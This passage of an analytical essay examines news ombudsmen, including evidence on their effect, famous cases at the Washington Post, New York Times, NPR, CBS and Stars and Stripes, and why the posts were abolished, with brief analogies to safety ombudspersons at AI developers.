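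These newspapers also tend to be larger and richer than the others. In 2007 the European Journalism Observatory reported that the 35 American ombudsmen worked at the newspapers with the largest circulations, which together had 38 per cent of the country's newspaper readers. Such papers can generally afford more editors and more time for checking. The News & Observer in Raleigh, North Carolina, appointed its first public editor in November 2004. Dorroh reports that its publisher had wanted one earlier but had to wait until the company saved money by consolidating its printing.

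Selection can also make ombudsmen look less effective than they are in comparisons between newspapers, if troubled newspapers are more likely to appoint them. The New York Times had rejected the idea for decades, and appointed Daniel Okrent as its first public editor in December 2003 only after its reporter Jayson Blair had plagiarised and invented stories. Other newspapers appointed ombudsmen because readers were losing faith in the papers. Moses, in *Increasingly, newspapers call on ombudsmen to cure what ails them*, links a rise in appointments to a December 1998 survey that showed the public was weary of mistakes, possible bias and sensationalism.

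Comparing the same newspapers before and after they appointed an ombudsman would solve part of the problem. But a newspaper that appoints one after a scandal usually tightens its editing at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change caused any improvement. Studies of AI developers would face the same difficulty, with far fewer cases. If the first company to appoint a safety ombudsperson had fewer incidents than its rivals, that might only be because it was already the most cautious.

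### Corrections and other changes

Some ombudsmen tried to measure results themselves. Zagoria says the Boston Globe's ombudsman published a yearly count of corrections, divided by department and by who was to blame. This put pressure on each department to do better the next year. According to Tate, the rate rose one year from two corrections every three days to four every five days, an increase of a fifth. She treats this as a rise in errors, but the Globe may have admitted a larger share of its errors.

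Nauman found that the Bee's corrections column had carried no correction on 90 of 208 days, and told readers that the paper must have chosen not to fix or acknowledge some of its mistakes. A low number of corrections can mean that a newspaper is leaving mistakes uncorrected, and paying or praising an ombudsman for reducing that number gives the newspaper a reason to correct less.

Ombudsmen and their supporters have also credited the role with specific changes, but only a few. Ben Bradlee of The Washington Post credited his ombudsmen with getting corrections a fixed place on page two, which management granted only after two successive ombudsmen had sent it memos for more than two years. Richard Cunningham remembered perhaps half a dozen specific changes of style or policy in his eight years as ombudsman of the Minneapolis Tribune, "but none of them were of great moment". When a reporter asked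 Nauman whether management had ever agreed with him and promised to act, he said no.

Zagoria reported more success at the Post. He persuaded reporters to ask whether people in traffic accidents had worn seat belts and whether buildings that burned had smoke detectors. He also got the paper to publish a weekly list of restaurants that had closed because they were unsanitary. He believed that officials paid more attention to safety equipment once reporters began asking about it, but he admitted that editors might dispute an ombudsman's claim to have caused a change.

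At the New York Times, someone other than the ombudsman credited the column with bringing about change. Alex Jones, a former Times reporter who was then running a press research centre at Harvard, told Dorroh that the paper had made changes "in direct response to the column". He mentioned a new system that separated misspelt names and other small errors from more substantial ones, and reserved editors' notes for particularly serious problems. Like the change at the Post, this one concerned how a newspaper admits errors. Ombudsmen know that subject well, and an editor can give way on it without giving up much.

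### Lawsuits and readers' trust

Supporters have often argued that an ombudsman saves money by preventing libel suits. Lynne Enders Glaser, ombudsman of The Fresno Bee in California and president of the ombudsmen's association, makes this argument in *Ombudsmen and the bottom line* (Glaser, 1995), but she concedes that she cannot prove it.

Her best evidence comes from the Iowa Libel Research Project, which studied 164 lawsuits. The researchers found that people typically complained to the news organisation before they sued, and that arrogance and indifference made them angrier. The journalist who wrote or edited the story usually handled the complaint and was defensive about it. Gilbert Cranberg, one of the researchers, said they recommended putting some distance between complainants and the people who dealt with the problem, and so "made a case for the ombudsman".

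The argument is reasonable but indirect, because a study of people who sued cannot show how many others an ombudsman talked out of suing. Gary Pruitt, a media lawyer and newspaper executive, said the results were also somewhat skewed because people do not like to admit suing out of greed or spite.

The direct estimates of how many lawsuits ombudsmen prevented are the ombudsmen's own guesses. Cunningham thought he had stopped between two and six readers from suing the Minneapolis Tribune in eight years, and Glaser was willing to bet that she prevented at least one case a year. Zagoria knew of people who had threatened a libel suit and then dropped the matter after a correction, but could not be sure that any of the threats were serious.

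Glaser reports that a newspaper in the mid-1990s spent on average "well over $100,000" defending a suit, and that the most common salary range among 23 ombudsmen surveyed in 1993 was $50,000 to $62,499. At those rates, Cunningham's two to six suits would have cost roughly $200,000 to $600,000 or more to defend, while eight years of salary would have come to between $400,000 and $500,000. Even if Cunningham's estimate is right, savings on lawsuits alone might not have covered an ombudsman's salary.

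Zagoria cites a mid-1980s study by the American Society of Newspaper Editors, which found that 70 per cent of newspaper readers had doubts about what they read, and that readers gave more credit to newspapers with ombudsmen. The selection problem applies here too, because readers may trust such a newspaper for its careful reporting and barely know that it has an ombudsman.

Charles Bailey, a former editor of the Minneapolis Tribune, wrote in 1990 that his impression, after ten years with three ombudsmen, was that they had reduced public hostility. He also thought it unrealistic to expect one person to change how people felt about a powerful institution. An editor's impression is weak evidence, but Bailey could at least compare how angry callers reacted over a long period. Okrent also believed that the public's opinion of The New York Times had improved. He told Dorroh that people thanked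 him because the paper seemed less arrogant, though people who liked his column would have been more likely to tell him so.

### What ombudsmen wrote about

Columns are better evidence than questionnaires in one respect, because anyone can read them. Tate read about 800 columns by American ombudsmen for her article and judged that they contained far more apology for the newspaper than sharp criticism. Many explained how hard it was to produce a newspaper, or defended a practice as the paper's policy. Others covered small details. Jack Gregg of San Diego's Evening Tribune pointed out that "flare" should have been "flair", and Lane Smith of The Seattle Times told readers that the paper had added the word "please" to the lines directing them to inside pages.

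Tate wrote as a journalist and gave no scoring rules, so another reader might have sorted the columns differently. She also found exceptions, including Harry Themal, the public editor of two newspapers in Wilmington, Delaware. In 1981 he accused them of making a minor incident at an antipoverty agency look like a major scandal. A year later he complained that their coverage of the agency was still unfair. The second complaint suggests that he was independent, but also that his earlier column had little effect.

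Cunningham, who read every ombudsman's column in the United States and Canada for the association's newsletter, disagreed with Tate's approach. He accepted that some columnists were "less than ideal" but argued that a bad columnist could be a good ombudsman, because ombudsmen do much of their work by telephone and letter. The objection is sound, but readers can't see those calls and letters, so they have to take the most important part of the job on trust.

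Roessner and Creech studied editorials, commentary and readers' letters as well as columns. They searched the archives of large American newspapers and kept only pieces of more than 400 words. This method suits their subject, which is how newspapers defended their authority in public, but it cannot measure how ombudsmen affected the reporting. The newspapers also chose which letters to print. One letter, from a Washington reader in 1979, praised the Post's departing ombudsman, Charles Seib. The reader's one concern was that he did not know how often Seib passed complaints to the editor and the publisher.

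### Glasser's charge against ombudsmen

Glasser charged that ombudsmen blame individuals and leave the institution's standards alone. In a study that the Canadian magazine Ryerson Review of Journalism cited in 1989, he described their criticism as "focused on reporters' conduct" and inclined to shy away from deeper issues. This differs from Tate's complaint about timid columns, because an ombudsman could be harsh every week and still blame only reporters.

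One reason is that, as the magazine found, Canadian ombudsmen usually waited for a reader to complain before they investigated. Clair Balfour of The Gazette in Montreal handled more than 3,000 complaints in 1987, about 12 every working day. Barry Mullin of the Winnipeg Free Press said an ombudsman could see a glaring error that no reader called about. Readers notice a wrong name or an unfair headline, but seldom a subject that the paper never covers or a habit that all newspapers share, so each complaint leads back to a particular story and the people who produced it.

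Several ombudsmen went beyond individual cases. Geneva Overholser used her column in The Washington Post to condemn the wide use of anonymous sources, and quarreled with the paper's reporters over it, according to Editor & Publisher's *Ombudsmen Overboard*. Pat Riley of the Santa Ana Register in California called the same practice "offensively pervasive", and told Tate that his newspaper had since reduced it. In 1981 the Post's Bill Green investigated a prize-winning story about a child heroin addict, which the reporter had made up. Roessner and Creech note that Green refused to make the reporter the scapegoat and wrote that the editors had "abandoned their professional skepticism".

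Complaints can also lead to broader criticism. In the 1970s, two readers accused The Toronto Star of opposite racial biases in its foreign coverage. According to the Ryerson Review of Journalism, the Star's ombudsman, Borden Spears, looked beyond the individual complaints to a common problem: both readers felt the newspaper was cheating them.

These cases show that ombudsmen sometimes criticise the institution. Glasser claimed only that they seldom do, and a handful of examples cannot establish how often it happened. Most of the examples also fit his argument that ombudsmen accept the profession's values and judge newspapers by them. Green and Riley held their newspapers to rules about checking and sourcing that most editors would have endorsed in principle. Overholser was bolder, because she attacked a practice that many reporters considered necessary.

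Balfour's practical reply to Glasser was that if an ombudsman solves enough small problems consistently, the decisions "establish patterns and standards" for the newspaper. Courts build up law in much the same way. Fidalgo's point that other critics can take up the deeper questions is also an answer to Glasser.

Both replies are fairly persuasive for newspapers, where the basic rules are old and anyone can read the results, but less so for AI developers. A safety ombudsperson who took up complaints one at a time might confirm that staff had run every test in the company's safety framework without ever asking whether the framework covered the right dangers. Outside critics would struggle to make up for this because they seldom see the internal evidence.

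## Cases that turned on the right to publish

Ombudsmen rarely have something seriously embarrassing to report, and surveys and counts of columns can't show what happens when they do. The evidence comes from a few well-known cases. At The Washington Post, The New York Times and NPR, the ombudsman could publish. The ombudsman at CBS News, an American television network, reports only to executives. At the BBC, the British public broadcaster, a newspaper made an internal memo public.

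### The Washington Post and the boy who did not exist

On 28 September 1980 the Post ran a front-page story by Janet Cooke, a 26-year-old reporter, about an eight-year-old heroin addict called Jimmy. Police searched Washington for 17 days without finding him. The story won a Pulitzer Prize on 13 April 1981. Two days later Cooke admitted that she had invented the boy, and resigned.

Outsiders had prompted the discovery. Cooke's old newspaper, the Toledo Blade in Ohio, noticed that the biography released with the prize did not match what it knew about her, and alerted the Associated Press (AP). The AP's questions led Vassar College to telephone Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, about a degree Cooke had claimed but never earned. Her editors then questioned her late into the night until she confessed.

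Bradlee turned to the ombudsman, Bill Green, who was on a year's leave from Duke University. Green (1981) stresses in *THE PLAYERS* that Bradlee "invited" him to investigate, because an order would have violated his autonomy. Bradlee and the publisher told the staff to disclose everything, and Green got an answer to every question he asked about the Post's handling of the story. Cooke would not see him, and one editor kept his private conversations with her confidential. Green conducted about 40 interviews and then typed for 28 hours without a break, according to Bukro (2016) in *Bill Green, Ombudsman Exemplar, Unsparing on Post’s Failure*. An assistant managing editor edited the result but changed nothing without Green's approval.

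The report ran on 19 April, starting on the front page and filling four inside pages. Green described how many of Cooke's colleagues had doubted her. Courtland Milloy, a reporter, had driven around with her looking for a second child addict, and saw that she didn't know the area where she said Jimmy lived. Milloy told the city editor, Milton Coleman, who suspected that Milloy was partly jealous. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, Cooke's first editor at the Post, told Coleman that she had never believed the story. Bob Woodward, who ran the local news staff, attributed the doubts to "professional jealousy" and supported the story for the Pulitzer. Bradlee said nobody had brought the doubts to him.

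Green wrote that Bradlee, his deputy and everyone else who had handled the story were wrong. He recommended that the Post refuse to print a story if the reporter would not name the source to an editor. He also wanted thorough checks on new recruits, and suggested the paper might stop entering contests. But he thought the editing system had failed because people didn't use it, "not because it is faulty", and he ended by saying that everyone at the Post should be proud of the paper.

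Bradlee came to Green's office to read the report the day before it ran. As Green remembered it, Bradlee called him an "ungrateful sonofabitch" and saluted him. The report's effect is harder to judge. Cooke had already resigned and the Post had apologised in an editorial. Bradlee told Green that no system could protect a newspaper from a pathological liar. Bukro, who thinks the report set the standard for ombudsmen, concedes that its lasting effect would be hard to measure.

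### The New York Times and Iraq's weapons

Between September 2002 and June 2003, the Times gave its readers a strong impression that Saddam Hussein had, or was acquiring, weapons of mass destruction. By the time Daniel Okrent became its public editor that December, that impression looked mistaken. At first he decided not to write about anything the paper had published before he arrived, but he changed his mind in early May 2004, as he explains in The New York Times' *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2004).

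On 18 May Okrent told Bill Keller, the executive editor, that he would write about the paper's duty to address the subject. Keller said an internal review was already under way, and they did not discuss it again. On 26 May, after reviewing hundreds of articles, the editors published their own note on page A10, *The Times and Iraq* (The New York Times, 2004). Rosenberg (2004), in *The Times sets its WMD record straight*, quotes their admission that the paper, like the administration, had apparently been "taken in".

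Okrent's column followed four days later. After speaking to nearly two dozen current and former staff, he reported that editors had sometimes ignored reporters who questioned a story, and that some colleagues who knew the subject well seemed never to have had the chance to object. He thought the editors' note was mostly right but did not properly explain what had gone wrong. He blamed the rush to be first, the competition for the front page, and too much trust in anonymous sources who wanted to promote a particular view.

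Many critics had blamed one reporter, Judith Miller. Okrent criticised her articles but also faulted her editors. He pointed out that in one case they had put a headline about radioactive material in Iraq above a piece in which Miller said at the start that the find was very unlikely to involve weapons. "The failure was not individual, but institutional," he wrote. Glasser said ombudsmen seldom reach that kind of conclusion.

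Susan Moeller, a professor interviewed by PBS (2004), suggested that Okrent's coming column was one reason the Times published the editors' note when it did, although she had no inside information. By Okrent's own account, he deserves less credit, because the review had begun before he spoke to Keller. His column may still have affected the timing, since the editors would have looked worse if he had published first.

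Keller did not try to stop Okrent, and the editors promised more reporting to correct the record. Okrent wanted that reporting to cover how sources had used the Times. But his column came 14 months after the invasion, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (2004) fairly described it as belated as well as scathing.

### NPR's foster-care series

In October 2011 NPR broadcast a three-part investigation by Laura Sullivan and Amy Walters into foster care in South Dakota. They reported that the state was taking Native American children from their families at an alarming rate and placing most of them in white homes, and that federal payments gave it a financial reason to do so. The series won a Peabody Award, a major broadcasting prize. Some listeners and state officials, including the governor, complained.

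NPR's ombudsman, Edward Schumacher-Matos, began investigating in earnest at the start of 2012. Officials who had refused to cooperate with the reporters were willing to talk to him, so he could get information the reporters had lacked. Columbia Journalism Review's *NPR dismisses an ombudsman report* (2013) notes that most of his new information came from the state, which had an obvious interest in helping him. Kelly McBride, a media ethics specialist writing for Poynter (2013), criticised him for not testing his findings on Native Americans.

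NPR executives saw a draft in September 2012 and met with him about it that December. He published the 80-page report on NPR's website on 9 August 2013. He concluded that the series had no proof for its main allegations, left out the state's response on many key points, and should not have aired as it was. He also challenged the claim that the federal government sent South Dakota almost $100 million a year for foster children. NPR acknowledged that this figure was unsupported, according to WNYC's *NPR, Ombudsman Differ On S. Dakota Indian Foster Care Series* (2013).

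Two senior executives replied the same night. They conceded four major flaws in the series, including a failure to separate conditions affecting all foster children in the state from those affecting Native American children. But they stood by its substance, called his analysis "deeply flawed", and declined to answer it point by point. They also said his long exchanges with state officials had made it harder for NPR's reporters to question those officials again. NPR then covered the dispute as a news story, and its top news managers took no part in preparing it.

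McBride thought Schumacher-Matos had found serious errors but had obscured them with arguments about statistics and which story NPR should have told. She believed a single substantial column would have worked better. This seems right, because a long report on so many subjects let NPR argue about his method instead of its mistakes. His conclusions were also narrower than they sounded. He told one of the grandmothers in the series that he did not know the full truth about what was happening in South Dakota, and had looked only at whether NPR had followed its own standards.

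The report doesn't seem to have changed much. MPR News' *Judging NPR* (2014) complained that NPR had immediately made the report almost impossible to find online, and that the ombudsman had been fairly silent in the following year. A right only to release findings would not prevent this. RTP's guaranteed airtime is better protection.

In the summer of 2014 NPR advertised for a new ombudsman who would deal in "fact gathering and explanation, not commentary or judgment". Alicia Shepard, a former NPR ombudsman, said in PressThink's *NPR downgrades and disables its ombudsman* that the description seemed to defeat the purpose of having one. iMediaEthics' *NPR hires new Ombudsman, Elizabeth Jensen* reports that NPR's chief executive then called the wording a mistake and NPR changed it. The advertisement could have been a reaction to the foster-care report, but the timing is the only evidence for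 that. NPR had extended Schumacher-Matos's term while it looked for a successor. McBride had feared that Schumacher-Matos would be the last NPR ombudsman, but she later became NPR's public editor.

### CBS News and an ombudsman who reports in private

CBS News belongs to Paramount, which merged with the media company Skydance in 2025. The merger needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator. Its chair, Brendan Carr, had been investigating a complaint about how the CBS programme 60 Minutes edited an interview with Kamala Harris during the 2024 election campaign. Donald Trump had also sued over the interview, and Paramount settled for $16 million. The FCC approved the merger in July 2025, after Skydance promised that CBS News would have an ombudsman for at least two years to examine claims of bias.

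On 8 September 2025 Paramount appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute think tank, as ombudsman of CBS News. *CBS News' new ombudsman has background and duties that differ* (Bauder, 2025) reports that Weinstein had little background in journalism and had donated to Trump's 2024 campaign. Viewers and employees can send him complaints. If he thinks one needs action, he raises it with Paramount's president and its head of television, who decide whether to take it to CBS News. Paramount said from the beginning that he would have no public role.

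The advantage of this reporting line is that Weinstein does not answer to the editors whose work he reviews. It is much less useful when the complaint is that the new owners and their appointees are interfering with the news. Two complaints of roughly that kind came up within four months.

In November 2025, 60 Minutes broadcast an interview with Trump. CBS also published the full transcript, so anyone could see what it had cut. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, sent Weinstein a formal complaint, which House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) published. Raskin objected that CBS had cut an exchange about Trump's pardon of a cryptocurrency executive, in which Trump said he would rather not be asked. CBS had also cut Trump's boast about the $16 million settlement, which he had told the interviewer she didn't have to broadcast.

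Raskin asked for Weinstein's own assessment. Paramount's general counsel replied instead and said that CBS had edited the interview for length. That may be true, since programmes often cut long interviews. But the transcript could not show why the editors had chosen those passages. An ombudsman with access to the editors could have asked them and published the answer.

The other dispute began in December, when CBS delayed a 60 Minutes report by Sharyn Alfonsi hours before its broadcast. She accused Bari Weiss, the new editor-in-chief, of meddling in the story, but CBS News has denied this. Alfonsi writes in *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark* that Weinstein never contacted her about it. She is not a neutral witness, especially since CBS later let her contract lapse, but she would know whether he had contacted her.

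By June 2026 Weinstein had been in the post for nine months and had neither commented publicly on CBS's coverage nor sent feedback to the staff as a whole, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What's he doing?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Two people said he had told employees that he was scheduled to work one day a month, though one person said he answered queries on other days. The New York Post put his pay at $250,000 a year, according to SAN's *CBS hires conservative ombudsman as part of merger pledge to report bias*. In June Weiss fired three 60 Minutes correspondents, and when an interviewer asked Carr whether Weinstein should investigate their complaints of interference, Carr said, "I don't think so."

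Paramount says Weinstein has been doing the job it described. In a statement, it said he had independently assessed the issues people brought to him and, "when appropriate", discussed them with executives at CBS News and Paramount. This could all be accurate, but an outsider would see the same thing whether Weinstein had sent the executives a dozen highly critical memos or none.

In September 2026 Paramount announced a separate editorial board. By the end of October, Weiss's first year had brought newsroom clashes, firings and falling ratings (Wulfsohn 2026, *Bari Weiss at CBS News*). In early December 2026 there was still no sign that Weinstein had published any findings.

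### The BBC memo

Private criticism can also become public without the employer's consent. *The BBC got caught manipulating the news* (Mark, 2026) reports that the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and the chief executive of BBC News, Deborah Turness, both resigned on 9 November 2025 after The Telegraph, a London newspaper, exposed an internal memo. The BBC also faced pressure from Donald Trump, who by the next day had threatened it with a $1 billion lawsuit over its editing of a documentary about the attack on the US Capitol. A year later the BBC had a new director-general, Matt Brittin, who wrote to staff about a different controversy, according to *BBC Charter may be amended to protect against antisemitism, Director General suggests* (Prinsley, 2026).

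The resignations show that keeping criticism private is not a reliable way for an employer to avoid a scandal. They don't show whether managers had taken the memo seriously before it became public. A leak is also a poor substitute for a right to publish, because the newspaper that obtains a memo can choose when to publish and which extracts to print.

### Publication or the editor's goodwill

Green's 1981 investigation depended largely on Bradlee's goodwill. Bradlee asked for it, told the staff to cooperate, and gave Green far more space than an ordinary column. He also had little left to protect, because the hoax was already a scandal and The Wall Street Journal had run its own account two days before Green's. A harsh report could help the Post recover its reputation. Keller, similarly, had started his own review before Okrent told him about the column.

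The NPR case is the better test because NPR's executives rejected the findings. They saw the draft almost 11 months before publication and were still convinced that Schumacher-Matos was wrong when the report appeared on NPR's own website. Without a right to publish, the disagreement would probably have stayed private.

Publication also pressed NPR to reply. Its executives publicly admitted four flaws while rejecting the report as a whole, and listeners could compare the two accounts. But publication could not make the executives accept the ombudsman's conclusions. Goodwill matters more for getting conclusions accepted, and for how much an ombudsman can find out. Green could not have explained the hoax in a few days if the Post's editors had refused to talk to him.

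### The case for private advice

Jeff Shell, the president of Paramount, called Weinstein's post a "transparency vehicle, not an oversight vehicle". That is an odd description of a job with no public role, but there are better arguments for private advice. Employees may speak more freely to someone who won't print what they say. A private adviser can also step in before a story runs, and managers may accept a criticism in private that they would fight in public. Private memos led the Post, though slowly, to give corrections a fixed place.

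CBS has another reason to be cautious about letting its ombudsman publish. The role exists because of a promise to a government regulator, and public criticism of the network's political coverage by its ombudsman could give officials a new way to attack it. Raskin feared that Weinstein was there to secure more favourable coverage of Trump. Keeping him silent in public does not remove that danger, because he could still press executives to soften a story, and viewers would be less likely to find out.

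Private warnings failed at both the Post and the Times. At the Post, Milloy and Aplin-Brownlee told an editor about their doubts, and at the Times, reporters questioned some of the weapons stories, but their superiors did not act. The people who gave these warnings were subordinates, so an adviser with direct access to the organization's leaders might have done better. The evidence is also biased against private advice, because a warning that stops a bad story leaves no scandal to study.

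An employer could keep the advice private and still publish how many complaints the adviser received, how many went to executives, and how often the executives acted. These figures need not identify any employee or source. Paramount could have given them when the Times asked about Weinstein's work, but its statement contained only a general assurance. AI developers have a stronger reason than broadcasters to withhold some details, since a full account of a model's dangerous abilities might help people misuse it, but they could still publish similar counts.

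### Why famous cases are misleading

McBride wrote that every good ombudsman produces "a few particularly noteworthy reports" while in the post. Most of the work is more like the routine reviews at the CBC, so anyone who judged the role by the Green and Okrent cases would expect far too much of it.

Both men were also writing about failures that others had already noticed. Their editors had strong reasons to cooperate, and readers were paying attention. An ombudsman who objects to an ordinary story has neither advantage and is easier for management to ignore. A big investigation also takes time away from other complaints. Schumacher-Matos spent about a year and a half on one three-part series.

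Even Green's report is evidence of how much an ombudsman can miss. He was already ombudsman when "Jimmy's World" appeared, and the hoax lasted more than six months. He describes colleagues who took their doubts to editors and others who kept quiet, but mentions nobody who brought doubts to him. His right to publish did not help against the hoax until outsiders had exposed it.

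## How ombudsmen were removed and their posts abolished

An ombudsman with a right to publish can still lose the job, because the employer can dismiss the person or abolish the post. In April 2026 the Pentagon dismissed the ombudsman of Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, but kept the post. The Washington Post (2013), The New York Times (2017) and the American sports network ESPN (2018) abolished theirs.

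### Stars and Stripes: an ombudsman who reported to Congress

The Pentagon pays part of the newspaper's costs and employs its staff, but for decades it left editorial decisions to them. In the late 1980s Congress became alarmed that military personnel were trying to suppress unfavourable news, including coverage of the Iran-Contra arms scandal. Congress required the paper to be editorially independent, and in 1991 it created the post of ombudsman to watch for interference and report to Congress at least once a year. Jacqueline Smith, the ombudsman the Pentagon dismissed, gives this history in her farewell column, *Ombudsman* (Smith, 2026).

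Smith's main task was to protect the newspaper from its owner, rather than to protect readers from the newspaper's mistakes as most news ombudsmen do, so doing her job well was bound to annoy the owner.

She began a three-year term in December 2023. On 15 January 2026 Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, announced on social media that the department would "refocus" the paper away from "woke distractions". On the same day, Smith writes, the Pentagon withdrew a federal regulation that would have legally protected the paper from interference. That left the paper with an old internal directive, which the department could change at any time.

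In March, a memo from the deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg, said that Stars and Stripes would keep its editorial independence. But it also barred the paper from using news agency stories and comic strips unless Parnell's office made an exception, and required all content to be consistent with "good order and discipline", a phrase from military law. Smith had sent her information straight to Congress. The memo required her to send it through the Pentagon's Legislative Affairs office first, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers* (2026). This weakened her reporting line several weeks before the Pentagon dismissed her.

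Smith objected in columns, in interviews and to the Armed Services committees of both houses. Her column of 8 April began by telling readers that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, didn't want them to see cartoons in the paper any more. The same day, six Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to rescind the memo. A week later Jamie Raskin and 38 other members of the House reminded Hegseth in a letter that the ombudsman reported directly to Congress so that his department could not interfere.

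Six days after that letter, the Pentagon dismissed Smith. The form gave five days' notice and no reason, and said "This action is not grievable." Parnell had announced the changes that Smith was criticising. The notice came from his office, and the publisher, Max Lederer, told the staff that Parnell would also choose her successor, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Pentagon fires ombudsman overseeing military newspaper after calling it 'woke'*.

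The Pentagon confirmed the dismissal but did not answer the Post's questions about the reason. Retaliation is the most likely explanation. Lederer called Smith "exceptionally diligent and thoughtful", which makes poor performance hard to believe. Her term had only eight months left, so dismissing her achieved little except to stop her criticism.

### Why reporting to Congress did not protect her

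Smith's reporting line carried her warnings to committees in both houses, and members of Congress repeated them in letters to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon employed her and could end her three-year term early without showing cause. Lederer could not protect her either, and he passed on the news of her dismissal after Parnell had notified him.

The Stars and Stripes ombudsman was still able to publish a farewell column in the paper after losing her job. Its full title accused the Pentagon of trying to silence her. Dorothy Smiljanich had been in much the same position at the St. Petersburg Times in 1980.

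Smith sued in June, arguing that the Pentagon had punished her for what she wrote, and asked the court to restore her to the post until her term ended. On 6 October a federal judge, Amit Mehta, refused to reinstate her but allowed the case to continue. He concluded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not cover the April column because she had written it as part of her official duties. But he was uneasy about applying that rule to all journalists employed by the government, writing that it would make the amendment "but a hollow promise" for those at Stars and Stripes and perhaps for its ombudsman.

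On this reasoning, an ombudsman gets the least protection for criticism that is part of the job. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a journalist at a private company cannot use it against the employer at all. For most ombudsmen, the written terms of the post therefore matter more than free speech law. Courts are also slow. Smith's term would have run out at the end of 2026, so even if she wins her case, it may be too late for her to return.

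### The editor, the publisher and the empty post

The Pentagon removed the newspaper's managers as well as its ombudsman. In the summer of 2026 it installed a Navy public affairs officer, Captain William Urban, as Lederer's deputy without telling Lederer beforehand. Lederer announced that he would retire, but on 21 August the Pentagon dismissed him, along with the editor-in-chief, Erik Slavin, and a reporter, Lara Korte. In *Stars and Stripes editor, reporter fired for insubordination after doing CBS interview* (Noveck, 2026), Slavin says his offence was telling CBS that any censorship of news for service members would be a "red line".

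Korte recalls in Columbia Journalism Review's *Stars and Stripes and Lawsuits* (2026) that her bosses had praised her part in the same interview. All three sued. Another judge declined to block the dismissals of Slavin and Korte, again because they had spoken as part of their official duties. He said that in the interviews they had "largely toed the company line", according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge refuses to block Pentagon from firing Stars and Stripes staffers*.

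In October the Pentagon made Christian Devine, its principal adviser on public affairs policy, the acting publisher. *Pentagon names public affairs official Stars and Stripes acting publisher* (Fischer, Demarest and Falconer, 2026) reports that Devine kept his public affairs role and answers to a senior public affairs official. Parnell said Devine was committed to the paper's editorial independence. When reporters asked what would keep the two jobs separate, he replied that Devine was expected to act in the best interest of both the newspaper and the department. An ombudsman would normally examine an answer like that, but the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's chronology, which runs to 10 November 2026, mentions no successor to Smith.

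Other people kept objecting. Two members of the newspaper's advisory board had sued over the March memo, and three senators asked Hegseth why he had installed Urban. But none of them had Smith's duty to monitor the paper and report to Congress, and the senators may stop asking because they have many other concerns.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Two proposals in Congress address different parts of the problem. One, the *Stars and Stripes Editorial Independence Act of 2026*, which Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Richard Blumenthal introduced in May 2026, would put the newspaper outside the military chain of command by law and forbid the "calculated withholding" of news unfavourable to the government. It would also require a publisher with independent professional experience in the news media. The bill's preamble praises the ombudsman, but the bill has no rules on the ombudsman's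 appointment, term or dismissal.

The Senate Armed Services Committee then added the proposal to its annual defence bill. According to *Shaheen Secures Key National Security and New Hampshire Wins*, from Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office, the committee's version also requires the newspaper to maintain an ombudsman. This requirement alone would not have kept Smith in her job, because the Pentagon never abolished her post.

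Representative Sara Jacobs of California proposed making the ombudsman harder to remove. Her *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Jacobs, 2026) would let only the publisher remove the ombudsman, and only for "documented misconduct or performance failure". The publisher would have to send both Armed Services committees a detailed justification and the evidence within five days. The ombudsman would be independent of the defence secretary, and no Pentagon official could interfere with the ombudsman's duties.

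Under these rules the Pentagon could not have dismissed Smith on a form that gave no reason. The amendment still has three weaknesses:

- It relies on the publisher, whom the Pentagon can replace. Since October the acting publisher has been a Pentagon public affairs official.
- It sets a term of "not more than three years" but no minimum, so a publisher could appoint somebody for six months and see how they behave.
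- The duties it lists are giving advice and briefing Congress once a year. Writing a column is not among them, and the ban on interference covers only the listed duties.

Neither proposal had become law by the summer. In July the House passed its version of the defence bill while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

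### Why the Post, the Times and ESPN closed the post

In 2013, Marty Baron, the executive editor of The Washington Post, ended the paper's 43-year practice of employing an ombudsman. He had already said that plenty of people outside the newsroom criticised the paper's journalism.

The New York Times followed in 2017, replacing its public editor with an online Reader Center run by its own staff. Its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, told the staff in a memo that followers on social media and readers across the internet now acted together as a watchdog, "more vigilant and forceful than one person could ever be". He argued that the Times should listen to all of them "rather than to channel their voice through a single office". Columbia Journalism Review's *Public editors disappear as media distrust grows* (2017) adds that the Times also kept a standards editor, who worked with other editors on readers'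 complaints and corrections. Readers could still complain and get an error fixed, but they no longer had an independent person to tell them in public whether the Times had been at fault.

ESPN decided to drop its public editor in 2018, after the term of the last one, Jim Brady, had ended. Kevin Merida, who chaired ESPN's editorial board, said the Post and the Times had dropped the role because it "had outlived its usefulness", largely thanks to "real-time feedback of all kinds". Columbia Journalism Review's account mentions no replacement. Each closure made the next one easier to defend, and Merida relied heavily on the example of two more prestigious newsrooms.

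Few readers or viewers seem to have minded losing an ombudsman, and an employer that expects no protest from its audience has little reason to keep paying someone to criticize it. Brady said he would love to report that the public was outraged, but didn't know "if they feel that at all". Margaret Sullivan, a former public editor of the Times, doubted that most readers had understood what she did.

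### Whether online critics made the post redundant

Ben Smith, the editor of BuzzFeed, put the argument against paying ombudsmen most bluntly when he said "we don't actually have to pay people to criticize us" (Poynter, 2017). He had a point, because outsiders have often been better than ombudsmen at spotting errors. They exposed Janet Cooke's hoax at the Washington Post long before social media existed. Thousands of readers will usually notice more than one person, and outside critics don't depend on the newspaper for their salary.

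Online critics have also taken over some of the ombudsman's work. Derek Donovan, who was ombudsman of The Kansas City Star for 12 years, remembered a public telephone line that rang constantly during the five hours a day it was open. Most of the conversation later moved to email and Facebook, so a newspaper that wants only to hear complaints no longer needs someone to answer the phone.

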